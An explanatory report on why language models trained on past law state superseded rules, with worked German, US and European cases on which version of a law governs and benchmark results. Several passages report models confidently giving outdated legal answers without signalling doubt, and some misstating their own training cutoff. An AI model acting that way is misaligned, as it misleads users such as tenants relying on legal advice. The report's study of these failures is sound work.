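# How AI systems trained on past law keep up with legal change

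## Why a trained model's law goes out of date

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn the law from text collected up to a certain date. Legislatures, agencies and courts keep changing the law after that date. A model that answers a legal question from memory may therefore state a rule that no longer exists, usually as confidently as it states a current one. Lawyers have begun to rely on such answers. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a study of how models handle changes in German statutes, cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which use of these tools in legal practice rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. Of those users, 73% used them for legal research.

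A small change in German tenancy law shows most of the difficulty. A residential tenant whose landlord gives notice may object if leaving would be a particular hardship, and section 574b of the German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB) sets the form of the objection. The legal publisher Haufe explains that the tenant formerly had to object in writing, which ordinarily means on paper with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, "text form" has been enough. Text form means a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it, so an email qualifies (Bundesgesetzblatt, Germany's federal law gazette, 2013).

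Prior and colleagues based a test question on this change. A tenant receives notice on 10 February 2025, finds nowhere else to live, and on 20 February emails the landlord an objection with reasons. The landlord rejects it because no hand-signed letter has arrived. The tenant's objection is valid in form, although two months earlier the landlord would have been right to reject it.

### What a model retains from its training

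Developers train a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next word in existing text and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to make the correct word a little more probable. After training on enough passages about tenancy, the model is likely to end a sentence on how a tenant must object with "in writing". Researchers call what a model can state without looking anything up its parametric knowledge. This knowledge is a poor substitute for a law library because the weights don't hold separate, dated editions of the law. Training on passages from many different years changes the same weights, and nothing in the procedure records that a later passage replaced an earlier one.

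A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data include little or no material. This date is less exact than the term suggests. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which the quality of their answers dropped. For xAI's Grok-4, the drop came in late 2024, which fits the developer's declared cutoff of November 2024, but the model gave November 2023 when asked. Claude Sonnet 4's answers first got worse in February 2023 and collapsed in December 2024, close to its declared cutoff of January 2025. It declined to answer nearly half the questions about events between the two drops. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a declared cutoff of July 2024 and a measured one of September 2023, but gave its own cutoff as September 2021.

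In legal work, a model's declared cutoff is best treated as the latest date its knowledge of the law could reach. A model's own account of its cutoff is very unreliable. A change made a year before the cutoff may still be missing, probably in part because people go on writing about a change for years. If an amendment is three months old at the cutoff, the training data can include only three months of commentary, judgments and template letters that reflect it, but may include decades of material based on the wording it replaced.

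A model's training cutoff normally stays the same until its developer releases a successor. Pęzik and colleagues point out that further training of a large model is often impractical and risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on new data damages what the model learned before. The usual workaround is retrieval, in which software fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model. If the software supplies the current text of section 574b, the model does not have to rely on its training for the wording.

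### How law changes, and what text it leaves behind

Some changes in the law remove the old wording from the official books and others leave it in place, but none removes it from the copies that developers collect for training.

Legislation is enacted when the legislature adopts it, but it binds only from its commencement, which can be a different date. The *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2024), an act to reduce red tape, changed section 574b, a rule on tenants' objections. The act is dated 23 October 2024 and appeared in the gazette on 29 October. By default, its provisions took effect on the first day of the following quarter, 1 January 2025, but one applies from 1 January 2024, before parliament had passed the act, and another does not start until 1 January 2030. In December 2024, the change to section 574b had therefore been enacted but was not yet in force.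 A model's cutoff can fall between enactment and commencement. Prior and colleagues used a cutoff of 1 November 2024, three days after the act appeared in the gazette, for the models they tested on recent amendments.

A new law may also displace an older rule on the same subject without mentioning it, and the older words stay in print until someone removes them. Amendments are more explicit, but not much easier to learn from. The 2024 act changes section 574b without reprinting it. It only gives an instruction to replace the word "schriftlich" (in writing) with "in Textform" (in text form) in the first sentence of subsection 1. To see the new rule, a reader has to apply that instruction to the old code or wait for a publisher to issue a consolidated text, which is the statute with all its amendments worked in.

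The official consolidated text then carries the new wording, but older copies stay as they were. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) hosts an official English translation of the Civil Code from August 2021. The International Commission of Jurists has the Federal Ministry of Justice's *German Civil Code* (2012), a translation that includes amendments up to July 2011. A regional branch of the German Red Cross has the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch* on its site, in the wording of June 2015. All three predate the change to section 574b, and a developer who gathers text from the web can pick them up as easily as the current code. Old editions keep accumulating. Parliament amended the Code on 3 February 2026, through the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Verbrauchervertrags- und des Versicherungsvertragsrechts* in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026),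 only six weeks after it had last done so.

Repeal ends the legal force of a provision or a whole act. The 2024 act, for instance, repealed a law on coal subsidies. Official collections can drop a repealed text while textbooks and archived pages keep it. A statute with a built-in end date expires on that date without any new document, and the only sign may be a clause in the statute itself, which a model has to compare with today's date.

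Regulations, the detailed rules that agencies and ministries make under a statute, can change while the statute's wording stays the same. Limits on workplace exposure are a typical example. Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, whether 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in factory workers called for intervention. EU exposure rules of February 2024 had made that figure the limit, but by their measurement the model's training data ended around October 2023. The model answered from outdated American standards with higher, less protective thresholds. It did not mention the EU limit or express any doubt.

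A court overrules a precedent when it decides in a later case that the precedent's rule no longer holds. An appeal court reverses when it overturns the judgment below in the same case, and vacates when it strips that judgment of effect, often without deciding the opposite. Each time, the earlier opinion stays in the law reports word for word, with no warning that another document has changed its status. A leading case that lawyers have cited for forty years will also have generated far more text than the decision that ended its authority.

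### Why the model does not notice

A model trained before the change would probably answer that the tenant's emailed objection is formally invalid and that the landlord was entitled to reject it. Its reasoning would be that section 574b requires the objection to be in writing, that writing requires a signature by hand, and that an email has none. Every step was correct in December 2024. Section 568, a neighbouring rule, seems to support the answer because it still requires written form for the notice of termination itself, which the 2024 act did not change. The reasoning is consistent, so nothing in it signals a need to check it. A tenant who accepts the answer may abandon a valid objection. Prior and colleagues found that models without access to outside sources mostly applied superseded provisions with this kind of confidence, although the prompt had given them a set sentence for declining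 to answer.

A model may give an out-of-date answer without any measurable sign of uncertainty. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested for such signs in six small open models, using questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of changed facts from unchanged ones and 0.5 means chance, existing detection methods scored between 0.49 and 0.57, including those that measure how unsure a model is of its next word. A model's uncertainty largely reflects disagreement or sparse coverage in the text it learned from, and people writing about section 574b before the reform had no reason to disagree.

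A detector that Elbadry and colleagues trained on the models' internal activations did much better, at 0.83 to 0.95, so the activations carry some information about whether a fact is still current. But the researchers had to train the detector with labels for facts they already knew had changed, and an ordinary user sees only the model's answer. It is unclear whether the result applies to statutes, because the facts tested were all about who holds a post or owns a firm.

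One possible fix is to tell the model today's date, as many chat products do in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of a date in the prompt, both by asking models for the current year and by inferring it from their verb tenses. After "In 1960 there", a model should expect "was", and at some later year "is" or "will" becomes likelier. In 13 base models, which have not yet had the training that makes a chatbot, the year of that switch was on average within ten months of the training cutoff. In chat-trained models, stating a different year in the prompt changed the year they reported in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%. The experiment tested verb tense rather than legal knowledge, but it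 shows that a model can give the right date while other parts of its behaviour still reflect the year its training ended.

A model may also fail to apply a new rule that was in its training data. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34 and abolished all 696 districts, which changed every postal address. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, tested 67 models and found at least 20 that had learned of the reform, meaning they could usually name the new province when the question mentioned the reorganisation. When the question mentioned neither the reorganisation nor a date, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Putting a post-reform date at the start of the question raised this to as much as 100%.

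The questions in that comparison named the old province, which may have prompted the old answer, so Phan and Nguyen also tested addresses without the province. With step-by-step reasoning switched off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still named only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never named only the old province. A model can evidently have learned both versions of a rule and still give the older one unless the question makes clear which time it is about. A model trained in 2026 may well have learned both "schriftlich" and "in Textform", so it would be prudent to include the date of the email in the question.

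Access to a search engine does not solve the problem by itself, because the model must first treat the question as one that depends on time. Pęzik and colleagues warn that it may not do so. The tenant's question does not mention a reform, and the only clue that the answer depends on time is a pair of dates in February 2025.

### Three errors that need separating

The answer that the email is invalid is a stale answer. It applies superseded law, a rule that lawmakers or courts have since replaced, to a case that newer law governs. Prior and colleagues call this post-cutoff staleness when the law changed after the model's training data ended. The Vietnamese results show that a model can also give stale answers about changes it has learned.

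Recency bias is the opposite error, a tendency to apply the newer version of a rule when an older one governs. Suppose the tenant had sent the email on 10 December 2024 and the dispute reached a court in 2026. The objection needed written form on the day the tenant made it, so a model that applies the present wording of section 574b will wrongly call it valid. A crude fix for staleness, such as an instruction always to use the latest text, produces this error. Legal rules, including those on retroactive statutes, determine which version governs a case.

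Invented authorities, such as cases no court ever decided, are a different problem from outdated law because they were never the law.

People are trying several ways to deal with outdated answers. Governments publish statutes as machine-readable data with the dates they are in force, and some write rules directly as computer code. Engineers build retrieval systems that fetch a provision as it stood on a stated date, or they let the model search the web. Legal publishers run citators, which record how later cases and statutes have treated an authority. Developers can train an existing model further on newer text, or change selected weights to replace one learned fact with another. They can also train a model to warn the user or decline to answer when a question may depend on law newer than its training data.

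## How lawyers find the version that governs a case

In the tenancy dispute, the wording in force on the day of the email also decided the case, but sometimes a different version does. For example, a German court may have to apply a wording that parliament replaced in July 2021 to an auditor's mistake of March 2022. Lawyers therefore distinguish the version in force on a date, which is the wording legally effective that day, from the governing version, which decides the case. The rules for choosing between versions are called intertemporal or transitional law, and they vary by country and field.

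Written out as a procedure, the reasoning has seven steps:

1. Identify the event to which the rule attaches legal consequences, and its date.
2. List the versions of the rule that were in force on that date.
3. Read the commencement, transitional, saving and sunset clauses, which can change the result.
4. If those clauses leave the question open, apply the legal system's general rule on retroactivity.
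5. Separate rules of substance from rules of procedure.
6. In a criminal case, check whether a later law is milder.
7. Find the case law on the chosen version.

Lawyers seldom write all these steps down, and in many cases the second step settles which version governs. But following an instruction to "use the newest text" means skipping the first six steps.

### The date and the interval

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests on Chinese law, separates the time of statutes (when a text takes effect and when it ends) from the time of case facts (when things happened). Lawyers choose a version by matching the two, but the facts often include more than one date. For a rule on the form of a declaration, the relevant time is usually when the declaration was made. For inheritance it is the date of death, and for income tax it is the tax year. A claim for damages has at least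 four possible dates: the day of the breach, the day of the loss, the day the claimant sues and the day of judgment.

Once the date is fixed, finding the version in force is arithmetic. If a version starts on date *s* and ends on date *e*, it was in force on date *d* when

*s* ≤ *d* < *e*

Each version's interval includes its start date but not its end date, so if one version ends and the next begins on 1 January, only the new one is in force that day. If no version covers the relevant date, the rule was not in force then. If two versions cover it, either the data contain a mistake or the legislature kept two regimes in force at once.

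The Austrian service JUSLINE lists the country's auditor liability rule, *§ 275 UGB Verantwortlichkeit des Abschlußprüfers*, as in force from 17 June 2016 to 31 December 9999, a placeholder for a version with no known end. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attach a similar pair of dates to each article in a collection of Chinese statutes so that a search can filter by date. They take the date from the question, usually the year in which the events occurred. A year alone can't identify the right version if the rule changed partway through it.

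The interval is also only a provisional answer, because legislatures write clauses that depart from it. A commencement clause sets the start date, and a sunset clause sets the end date in advance. A transitional clause determines whether the old rule or the new one governs cases that span a change, and a saving clause keeps the old rule in force for rights and liabilities that arose under it.

### An auditor's mistake in March 2020

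Prior and colleagues built one of their test questions on section 323 of the German Commercial Code (Handelsgesetzbuch), which limits how much an auditor must pay for a negligent audit. In the question, an auditor carelessly misses serious irregularities in the accounts of a large company not listed on a stock exchange, and signs an opinion without reservations on 10 March 2020. The company later loses 1.2 million euros as a result and claims the full amount from the auditor.

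The breach of duty took place on 10 March 2020. According to a paper by the Bundestag's research service, the cap for negligence was then 1 million euros. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Stärkung der Finanzmarktintegrität* (2021), an act to strengthen the integrity of financial markets, raised the cap. For ordinary companies it is now 1.5 million euros, or 12 million if the auditor was grossly negligent. The new wording took effect on 1 July 2021, so the old cap applies and the company recovers 1 million euros. Someone who reads only the current code would award the full 1.2 million, which is 200,000 euros too much.

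Under the act, the old wording was in force up to and including 30 June 2021, so the end date in the formula above has to be 1 July. If a programmer enters 30 June instead, the formula will show neither version in force on that day.

A lawyer would next read the transitional clause, here article 86 of the Commercial Code's introductory act. Under that clause, the old cap applies only to statutory audits of financial years that began before 1 January 2022. The cap therefore depends on the financial year under audit, not on the day of the mistake. An opinion signed in March 2020 can only concern a year that began before 2022, so the cap is still 1 million euros. The remaining steps don't change this, because Parliament has itself settled retroactivity, a cap on damages is a matter of substance, and the claim is not criminal. The lawyer can then look for judgments on the old wording.

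Prior and colleagues print a shortened answer that reaches the same sum from the date of the breach alone, without mentioning the transitional article. This makes no difference on their facts. But suppose the auditor had examined the accounts for the calendar year 2021 and signed on 10 March 2022. The new wording had then been in force for eight months, so the interval formula selects it. Under the transitional article, however, the old cap governs because the financial year began on 1 January 2021, and the company again recovers only 1 million euros. Both the newest text and the text in force on the day of the breach give the wrong answer. Even a date-filtered search that worked perfectly would supply the wrong paragraph, unless it also supplied the transitional article.

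The choice of version matters more when the auditor was grossly negligent. The old cap did not depend on how careless the auditor had been. On a loss of 10 million euros, a grossly negligent auditor of the 2021 accounts would owe 1 million under the governing version and the full 10 million under the newest.

Transitional clauses can also be incomplete or appear in unexpected places. *WPK Magazin 3/2021* (2021), the journal of the German chamber of auditors (Wirtschaftsprüferkammer), points out that article 86 covers only statutory audits of annual accounts. Other statutes apply the cap in section 323 to other work, such as the examination of company mergers, but parliament provided no transitional rule for that work. The chamber argues that courts should apply article 86 by analogy, since nothing justifies treating the two kinds of work differently. It also warns its members that, until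 the higher courts agree, claimants may rely on the new caps for any breach since 1 July 2021. The amending act also shortened the period after which audit partners must rotate off a client, again without a transitional rule. Parliament added one a few weeks later in an act that mainly concerned notaries, so a lawyer or program that read only the amending act would have missed it.

### When a new law reaches past conduct

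Many acts contain no transitional clause. The encyclopedia entry *Retroactivity of Legislation (Update)* defines a statute as retroactive when it attaches new legal consequences to conduct from before it took effect. Most legal systems presume that statutes are not retroactive. The leading American authority is the US Supreme Court's April 1994 decision in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products*.

Barbara Landgraf worked at a plastic-bag factory in Texas from September 1984 to January 1986, where a colleague repeatedly harassed her. She resigned and later sued. Federal employment law then offered no damages for such treatment. Its main remedy was back pay for people who had lost their jobs because of it. The trial court found that she had left for unrelated reasons, so she received nothing. On 21 November 1991, while her appeal was pending, the president signed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which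 introduced compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination and let either side demand a jury when a claimant sought those damages. Landgraf asked for a new trial under the new act.

The act stated that it took effect upon enactment, but the Court said that an effective date alone does not even suggest that a statute covers earlier conduct. Landgraf's better argument was that two narrow provisions expressly excluded certain older cases, which would have been unnecessary unless the rest of the act included them. The Court thought this put far too much weight on two minor provisions in a long statute. It also noted that the president had vetoed a 1990 bill partly because it contained an express retroactivity clause, and that the 1991 act had no such clause, but it did not treat the omission as decisive.

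The Court adopted a two-part test. A court first asks whether Congress has expressly said how far the statute reaches, and if so, follows that. If not, the court asks whether applying the statute would take away rights a party had when it acted, increase liability for past conduct, or impose new duties on completed transactions. If it would do any of these, the court presumes that the statute does not apply unless there is clear evidence that Congress intended otherwise. Landgraf lost because the new damages would have increased liability for past conduct.

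American courts also used a rule close to "use the newest text". In *Bradley v. School Board of Richmond* (1974), the Supreme Court told courts to apply the law in effect when they decide a case, unless that would cause manifest injustice or Congress had directed otherwise. The appeals court in Landgraf's case started from this rule and reached its result through the injustice exception. Since 1994, courts have started from the opposite presumption, and a claimant who wants new liability for old conduct must show that Congress clearly intended it.

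In the United States and the United Kingdom, a legislature can usually make a civil statute retroactive by saying so clearly. The German constitution limits the legislature more tightly. The Federal Constitutional Court generally forbids statutes that change the legal consequences of completed events, but it generally permits those that change the future consequences of something still under way, subject to the protection of legitimate expectations.

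### Old law after its repeal

How long an old rule survives is a separate question from retroactivity, which concerns how far back a new rule reaches. Under the older common law, repealing a criminal statute ended every prosecution still pending under it. Legislatures reversed this rule with general saving statutes, which work as a saving clause for all their statutes.

Under section 109 of title 1 of the United States Code, repealing a statute does not extinguish any penalty, forfeiture or liability already incurred under it, unless the repealing act expressly provides that it does. Courts treat the repealed statute as still in force when enforcing such a liability. The same rule applies to temporary statutes that expire.

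Section 16 of the UK's Interpretation Act 1978 is wider than the American section 109. It protects rights and privileges as well as liabilities and penalties, and it allows investigations and proceedings to proceed as if the repeal had not happened. Like section 109, it also covers temporary acts that expire. It does not apply if "the contrary intention appears", which is on its face an easier test to meet than the American requirement of express words. The difference is smaller in practice, because the US Supreme Court accepted in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that Congress could displace section 109 by clear implication.

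Under either statute, people can still be liable under an act after it has been repealed. Someone who searches only the current code will not find these liabilities.

### Procedure

Rules about how courts and investigators conduct a case usually apply as soon as they are in force, even if the events in dispute are older, because people have less reason to rely on the rules of a future trial than on the rules about what conduct is lawful. The newest text is therefore normally the right one for questions of procedure, and a single judgment may apply the substantive law of 2020 and the procedural law of 2026.

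But a new procedural rule governs only the steps people take after it takes effect. The appeal court in Landgraf's case observed that new procedural rules apply to pending cases but do not invalidate what a court has already properly done. The Supreme Court accepted that a right to a jury would ordinarily apply to any trial held after the act took effect. Landgraf could not use that right because the act made it depend on a claim for damages, which she did not have.

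Another of Prior and colleagues' questions shows the same limit in a criminal investigation. On 3 March 2017, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver without asking the judge on duty. The order is unlawful because German law then required a judge's approval unless the delay would endanger the evidence. An amendment of 24 August 2017 let the police order samples without that approval for certain traffic offences. Although the rule is procedural and the trial might well take place in 2018, whether the order was lawful depends on the law in force when the officer gave it.

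A rule's label does not always determine whether it is substantive or procedural. For example, the most important European decision on milder penalties depended on a provision in a code of criminal procedure.

### Milder criminal law

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids convicting someone for conduct that was not an offence when it took place, or imposing a heavier penalty than the one that applied at that time. The article does not address penalties that are later reduced, but in *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 2)* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that a defendant is entitled to the lighter penalty.

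Franco Scoppola killed his wife in September 1999. The offence carried life imprisonment, and defendants facing a life sentence could not choose the summary trial that reduced other defendants' sentences. From 2 January 2000 they could, and the sentence after such a trial was 30 years. Scoppola chose a summary trial, and the court sentenced him to 30 years on 24 November 2000. A decree that took effect the same day restored life imprisonment for the gravest cases. The prosecution appealed, and the appeal court imposed a life sentence.

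The Strasbourg court found a violation. Although the sentencing provision was in the Code of Criminal Procedure, the court treated it as substantive criminal law because it fixed the length of the punishment. If the law changes between the offence and the final judgment, courts must apply the version most favourable to the defendant. In Scoppola's case, that version was in force for less than eleven months. It took effect after the offence, and the legislature replaced it before the final judgment, so both the newest text and the text in force on the day of the killing would have led to the wrong sentence.

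Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights expressly includes the milder-law rule. In the United States, the Constitution forbids retroactive increases in punishment but doesn't guarantee the benefit of a later reduction, and under section 109 the old penalty survives unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court found in *Dorsey* that Congress had done so, and defendants who had committed crack cocaine offences before a reform of August 2010 received the lighter mandatory minimums if they were sentenced after it. A European and an American court can therefore apply different versions of a law even when the dates and texts are the same.

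Chinese law also applies a later law if it is more lenient to the offender. Fan and colleagues choose the version by the date of the events, so their rule needs an exception for such cases. In their example, the 2009 and 2023 versions of article 74 of the Criminal Law, on probation, lead to opposite results on the same facts. They apply the earlier version to a case from 2010, which is correct as long as the later version is no more lenient.

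### A statute that lapses and returns

An invented statute, the Scooter Hire Act, shows how several of these rules work together. The act takes effect on 1 January 2020 and makes hiring out electric scooters without a permit an offence, with a fine of up to 5,000 euros. Under a sunset clause, it expires at the end of 31 December 2023. The legislature intends to renew it but misses the deadline. A renewal act restores the text from 1 April 2024, but raises the maximum fine to 8,000 euros and sets a new sunset at the end of 2027. It contains no transitional clause. In June 2024 prosecutors charge a company with hiring out scooters without a permit on three separate days.

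| Day of the offence | Version in force that day | Correct maximum fine | Maximum under the newest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2023 | Original act | €5,000 | €8,000 |
| 15 February 2024 | None | No offence | €8,000 |
| 10 May 2024 | Renewed act | €8,000 | €8,000 |

For the November charge, the interval runs from 1 January 2020 to 1 January 2024 and includes the day in question. The original act had expired by the time of the charge, but a general saving rule like the British or American one preserves the liability. The newest text still defines the offence correctly, but its higher fine cannot apply, because both the European Convention and the US Constitution forbid a heavier penalty than the law provided when the offence was committed.

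The February charge fails because no version of the act was in force then. Someone reading only the renewed act would be unlikely to suspect this, since its wording on permits matches the original and it need not mention the three-month gap. If the legislature had noticed the gap and declared that the act had continued without a break, the declaration could usually revive a civil liability such as an annual permit fee, in a country where clear wording is enough to make a law retroactive, but it could not make the February hire a crime.

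The May charge is straightforward, and the newest text is correct.

Suppose the renewal had lowered the maximum fine to 3,000 euros. An American court would still apply the 5,000-euro maximum to the November offence unless the renewal act indicated otherwise. Under *Scoppola*, the company would have a strong claim to the lower limit. It might even argue that the mildest law of the period was the one in February, when there was no offence. German law answers this argument in section 2 of the Criminal Code, under which a statute meant to apply only for a limited time continues to govern acts committed while it was in force, even after it lapses.

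### Case law on the chosen version

The last step is to check how courts have interpreted the governing text and whether any court has suspended it or struck it down. At this step lawyers mostly stop preferring older material, because courts generally apply their current understanding of a text to past events, on the theory that a judgment declares what the law meant all along.

*Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993) set a firm rule for American federal law. Once the Supreme Court applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, every court must apply the same rule in all cases still open on direct review, whether the events came before or after the ruling. Cases that have ended generally stay closed. Virginia had taxed the pensions of retired federal employees while exempting its own retirees' pensions. In 1989 the Supreme Court held, in a case from Michigan, that such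 a difference was unlawful. Virginia's highest court refused to apply that ruling to taxes from earlier years, and the Supreme Court reversed its decision.

Other courts sometimes limit how far their rulings apply to the past. In *Defrenne v. Sabena* (1976), the European Court of Justice held that workers could rely directly on the treaty's guarantee of equal pay for men and women. Because employers had not expected to owe years of back pay, the court limited the ruling to pay periods after the judgment, except for workers who had already brought a claim.

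A lawyer working on the audit of March 2020 therefore combines an old text with new readings of it. Even recent judgments on the 1.5 million euro cap may be of little use. The best authority might be a 2025 judgment on the wording that parliament replaced in 2021.

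## How often models state superseded law

Researchers have measured outdated answers mainly with questions they chose because the law had changed. The results show how often a model fails when a change affects the answer. Many legal questions concern rules that have not changed for decades, so these results don't show how often chatbot users get outdated advice. Most of the tests concern statutes, but other researchers have tested overruled cases.

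### Changed German statutes

The disputes over the tenant's email and the auditor's mistake come from a set of 312 questions on six German statutes. Prior and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro Preview to write 697 candidate questions from dated versions of the statutes. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer then rejected more than half, including those where the old and new wording led to the same result. Of the remaining 312, 115 depend on wording that took effect after 1 November 2024, 113 depend on an older version of a single provision, and 84 depend on several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

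Each model answered in four settings. In the closed-book setting it had only what it had learned in training, and in another it could use web search. In the remaining two, software read the date of the events from the question and supplied only provisions in force on that date. A different model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then graded each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it cited and the version it applied. The table gives the percentage of answers with full marks for outcome, shown as a range where the two date-filtered methods differ.

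| Questions | Model | Closed-book | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 | 47 | 83 |
| After the cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 | 63 | 83–87 |
| Older version, one provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 | 47 | 73 |
| Older version, one provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 64 | 79–81 |
| Older version, one provision | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 40 | 44–50 |
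| Older version, several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43 | 39 | 57–62 |
| Older version, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 64 | 74–79 |
| Older version, several provisions | DeepSeek v3.2 | 27 | 30 | 39–45 |

ChatGPT-5.1's 40% on the post-cutoff questions overstates what it knew. None of its closed-book answers got full marks for reasoning, and only 14% did for applying the right version. Many of the questions have two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful, so random guessing would get about half of those right. A model that always applied the old rule correctly would get almost all of them wrong, since the reviewers had removed questions where the change made no difference. Some of the correct outcomes were therefore probably lucky. For example, a model might call the tenant's email valid because it wrongly believes that an email counts as written form.

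Even when the software supplied the law in force, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 earned full marks for reasoning on only 46% to 51% of the post-cutoff questions. A score of zero is still very poor, but the realistic comparison is with about 50%, not 100%.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 of the 115 post-cutoff questions in the closed-book setting, while ChatGPT-5.1 declined none. The refusals are hard to interpret because the prompt told the models to rely solely on the legal texts provided, and this setting provided none. Claude may have been following that instruction rather than responding to any sign that the law might have changed.

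Web search helped some models much more than others, raising Claude Sonnet 3.7's score for the right version of the law from 5% to 56% on post-cutoff questions, but ChatGPT-5.1's only from 14% to 17%. Searching was optional for both models, which may account for part of the difference. On questions that needed older law, web search slightly lowered ChatGPT-5.2's share of correct outcomes. Date-filtered retrieval gave the best results for every model and type of question. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter on a subset of questions, accuracy fell substantially, so access to a statute database does not explain the whole gain.

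### A preference for newer law

The German results are less clear about recency bias. Prior and colleagues split the questions that needed older law into two groups at 30 October 2014. Average scores were 0.04 to 0.06 higher on the more recent events, but only the web-search setting showed statistically significant differences, of about 0.20 to 0.24. They suggest that search engines favour current pages and describe their evidence for a bias within the models as mixed.

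The comparison is also an indirect test. It shows whether a model does worse on law from 2010 than on law from 2020, but it would not detect a model that always applied today's wording, because that model would do equally badly on both.

In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the bias more directly. China replaced several statutes, including its Contract Law and Property Law, with a single Civil Code in 2021. The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which applied the old statutes and half the new code. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases, withheld the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied.

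The score is the number of provisions that both the model and the court named, in the same version, divided by the number that either named. If the court applied four provisions and the model named four, two of them the same, the model scores 2/6, or 0.33. With their reasoning modes on, all nine models scored above 0.70 on cases under the new Civil Code and below 0.25 on cases under the old statutes. In 69% to 94% of the errors, depending on the model, the model cited the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed. The reverse mistake made up at most 14%.

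Missing knowledge of the old law does not fully explain the models' errors. When Huang and colleagues showed them a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, they were right 88% to 100% of the time. All nine also scored above 80% on multiple-choice questions about when the new code applies to earlier events. But they often failed to use this knowledge when given a full case.

Reminding models to consider the timing of events and retroactivity helped a great deal, although the reminder did not say which version of the law to choose. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from at most 0.15 to at least 0.47, and GPT-5.4's score at high reasoning effort from 0.24 to 0.42. Claude Opus 4.6 improved much less, from 0.01 to 0.11 at its highest effort. Without the reminder, more reasoning made little difference to Gemini's or Claude's scores. Many models in Phan and Nguyen's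 tests on Vietnamese addresses needed a similar cue.

This is the strongest evidence of recency bias in these tests, but it comes from an unusual reform. Legislators rarely replace so much private law at once, and a new civil code attracts a lot of commentary. The bias may well be weaker for a small amendment to an obscure section. The researchers also chose the equal split between old and new law, so the results don't show how often the error would occur in a court's ordinary caseload.

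### Naming the version in force

A model can also fail at the earlier step of identifying which version of a law was in force on a given date. Li and colleagues asked eight models 452 questions of this kind, such as which version of China's Arbitration Law was valid on 2 March 1998. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning scored highest, at 60.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 60.0% without reasoning and 58.6% with it.

The models usually named the right statute. On average, 85% of their errors were in the label that identifies the version, such as the year of an amendment. GPT-5.4 often left the label out, which the test counted as naming the original statute. Reasoning roughly halved the share of its errors due to missing labels, but it invented more labels instead and its accuracy did not improve. This suggests that the missing labels were not just a formatting problem.

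A related task gave the models a version and a date and asked whether that version was in force. Scores were much higher, at 90.8% for GPT-5.4 and 92.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, both with reasoning. Part of the difference comes from guessing. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at even odds, its expected score is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*s* − 1

A score of 90.8% then corresponds to knowing about 82% of the answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 53.5%, which corresponds to knowing only 7%. When it had to name the version itself, it scored 12.8%.

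Guessing explains Llama's result better than it explains GPT-5.4's. The yes/no question also supplies a version label, which often contains a year, so a model can rule out a 2009 amendment as the law in force in 1998 without knowing the statute. A tenant or lawyer usually asks what the law requires without supplying a label, so the lower scores for naming the version better reflect ordinary use.

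Earlier models also mixed up versions when they cited individual provisions. In *CLAW*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected all 306 Chinese national statutes with their available past versions. They gave ten models the text of a provision and the version it came from, and asked for the provision's number. The best model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the correct article 58.8% of the time. OpenAI's models frequently cited repealed or invented provisions, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recited wording from an outdated version when asked for a different one.

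### How much the wrong version costs

The German questions are deliberately hard cases, because the change in the law alters every answer. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) used real disputes instead, checking 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts, some from as early as 1935, against the statutes as they stood on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of them, the court cited at least one section that the legislature later amended or repealed. The figure was 67.1% for the Supreme Court and 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions go back only to 2016.

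These percentages overstate how often the right answer has changed. A decision counts if even one section it relies on has been amended, including when the amendment only tidied the wording. The researchers turned 1,670 of the decisions into test cases, and 759 of these rely on sections that the legislature has amended but not repealed. In 331 of the 759, the amendment did not change the rule that decides the question.

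Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured the effect on models' answers by giving 13 models whose weights anyone can download the facts of each case and the sections the court had cited. Each model answered once with the text in force on the day of the decision and once with the current text. Three other models graded the answers on the 0-to-10 scale that Thai bar examiners use.

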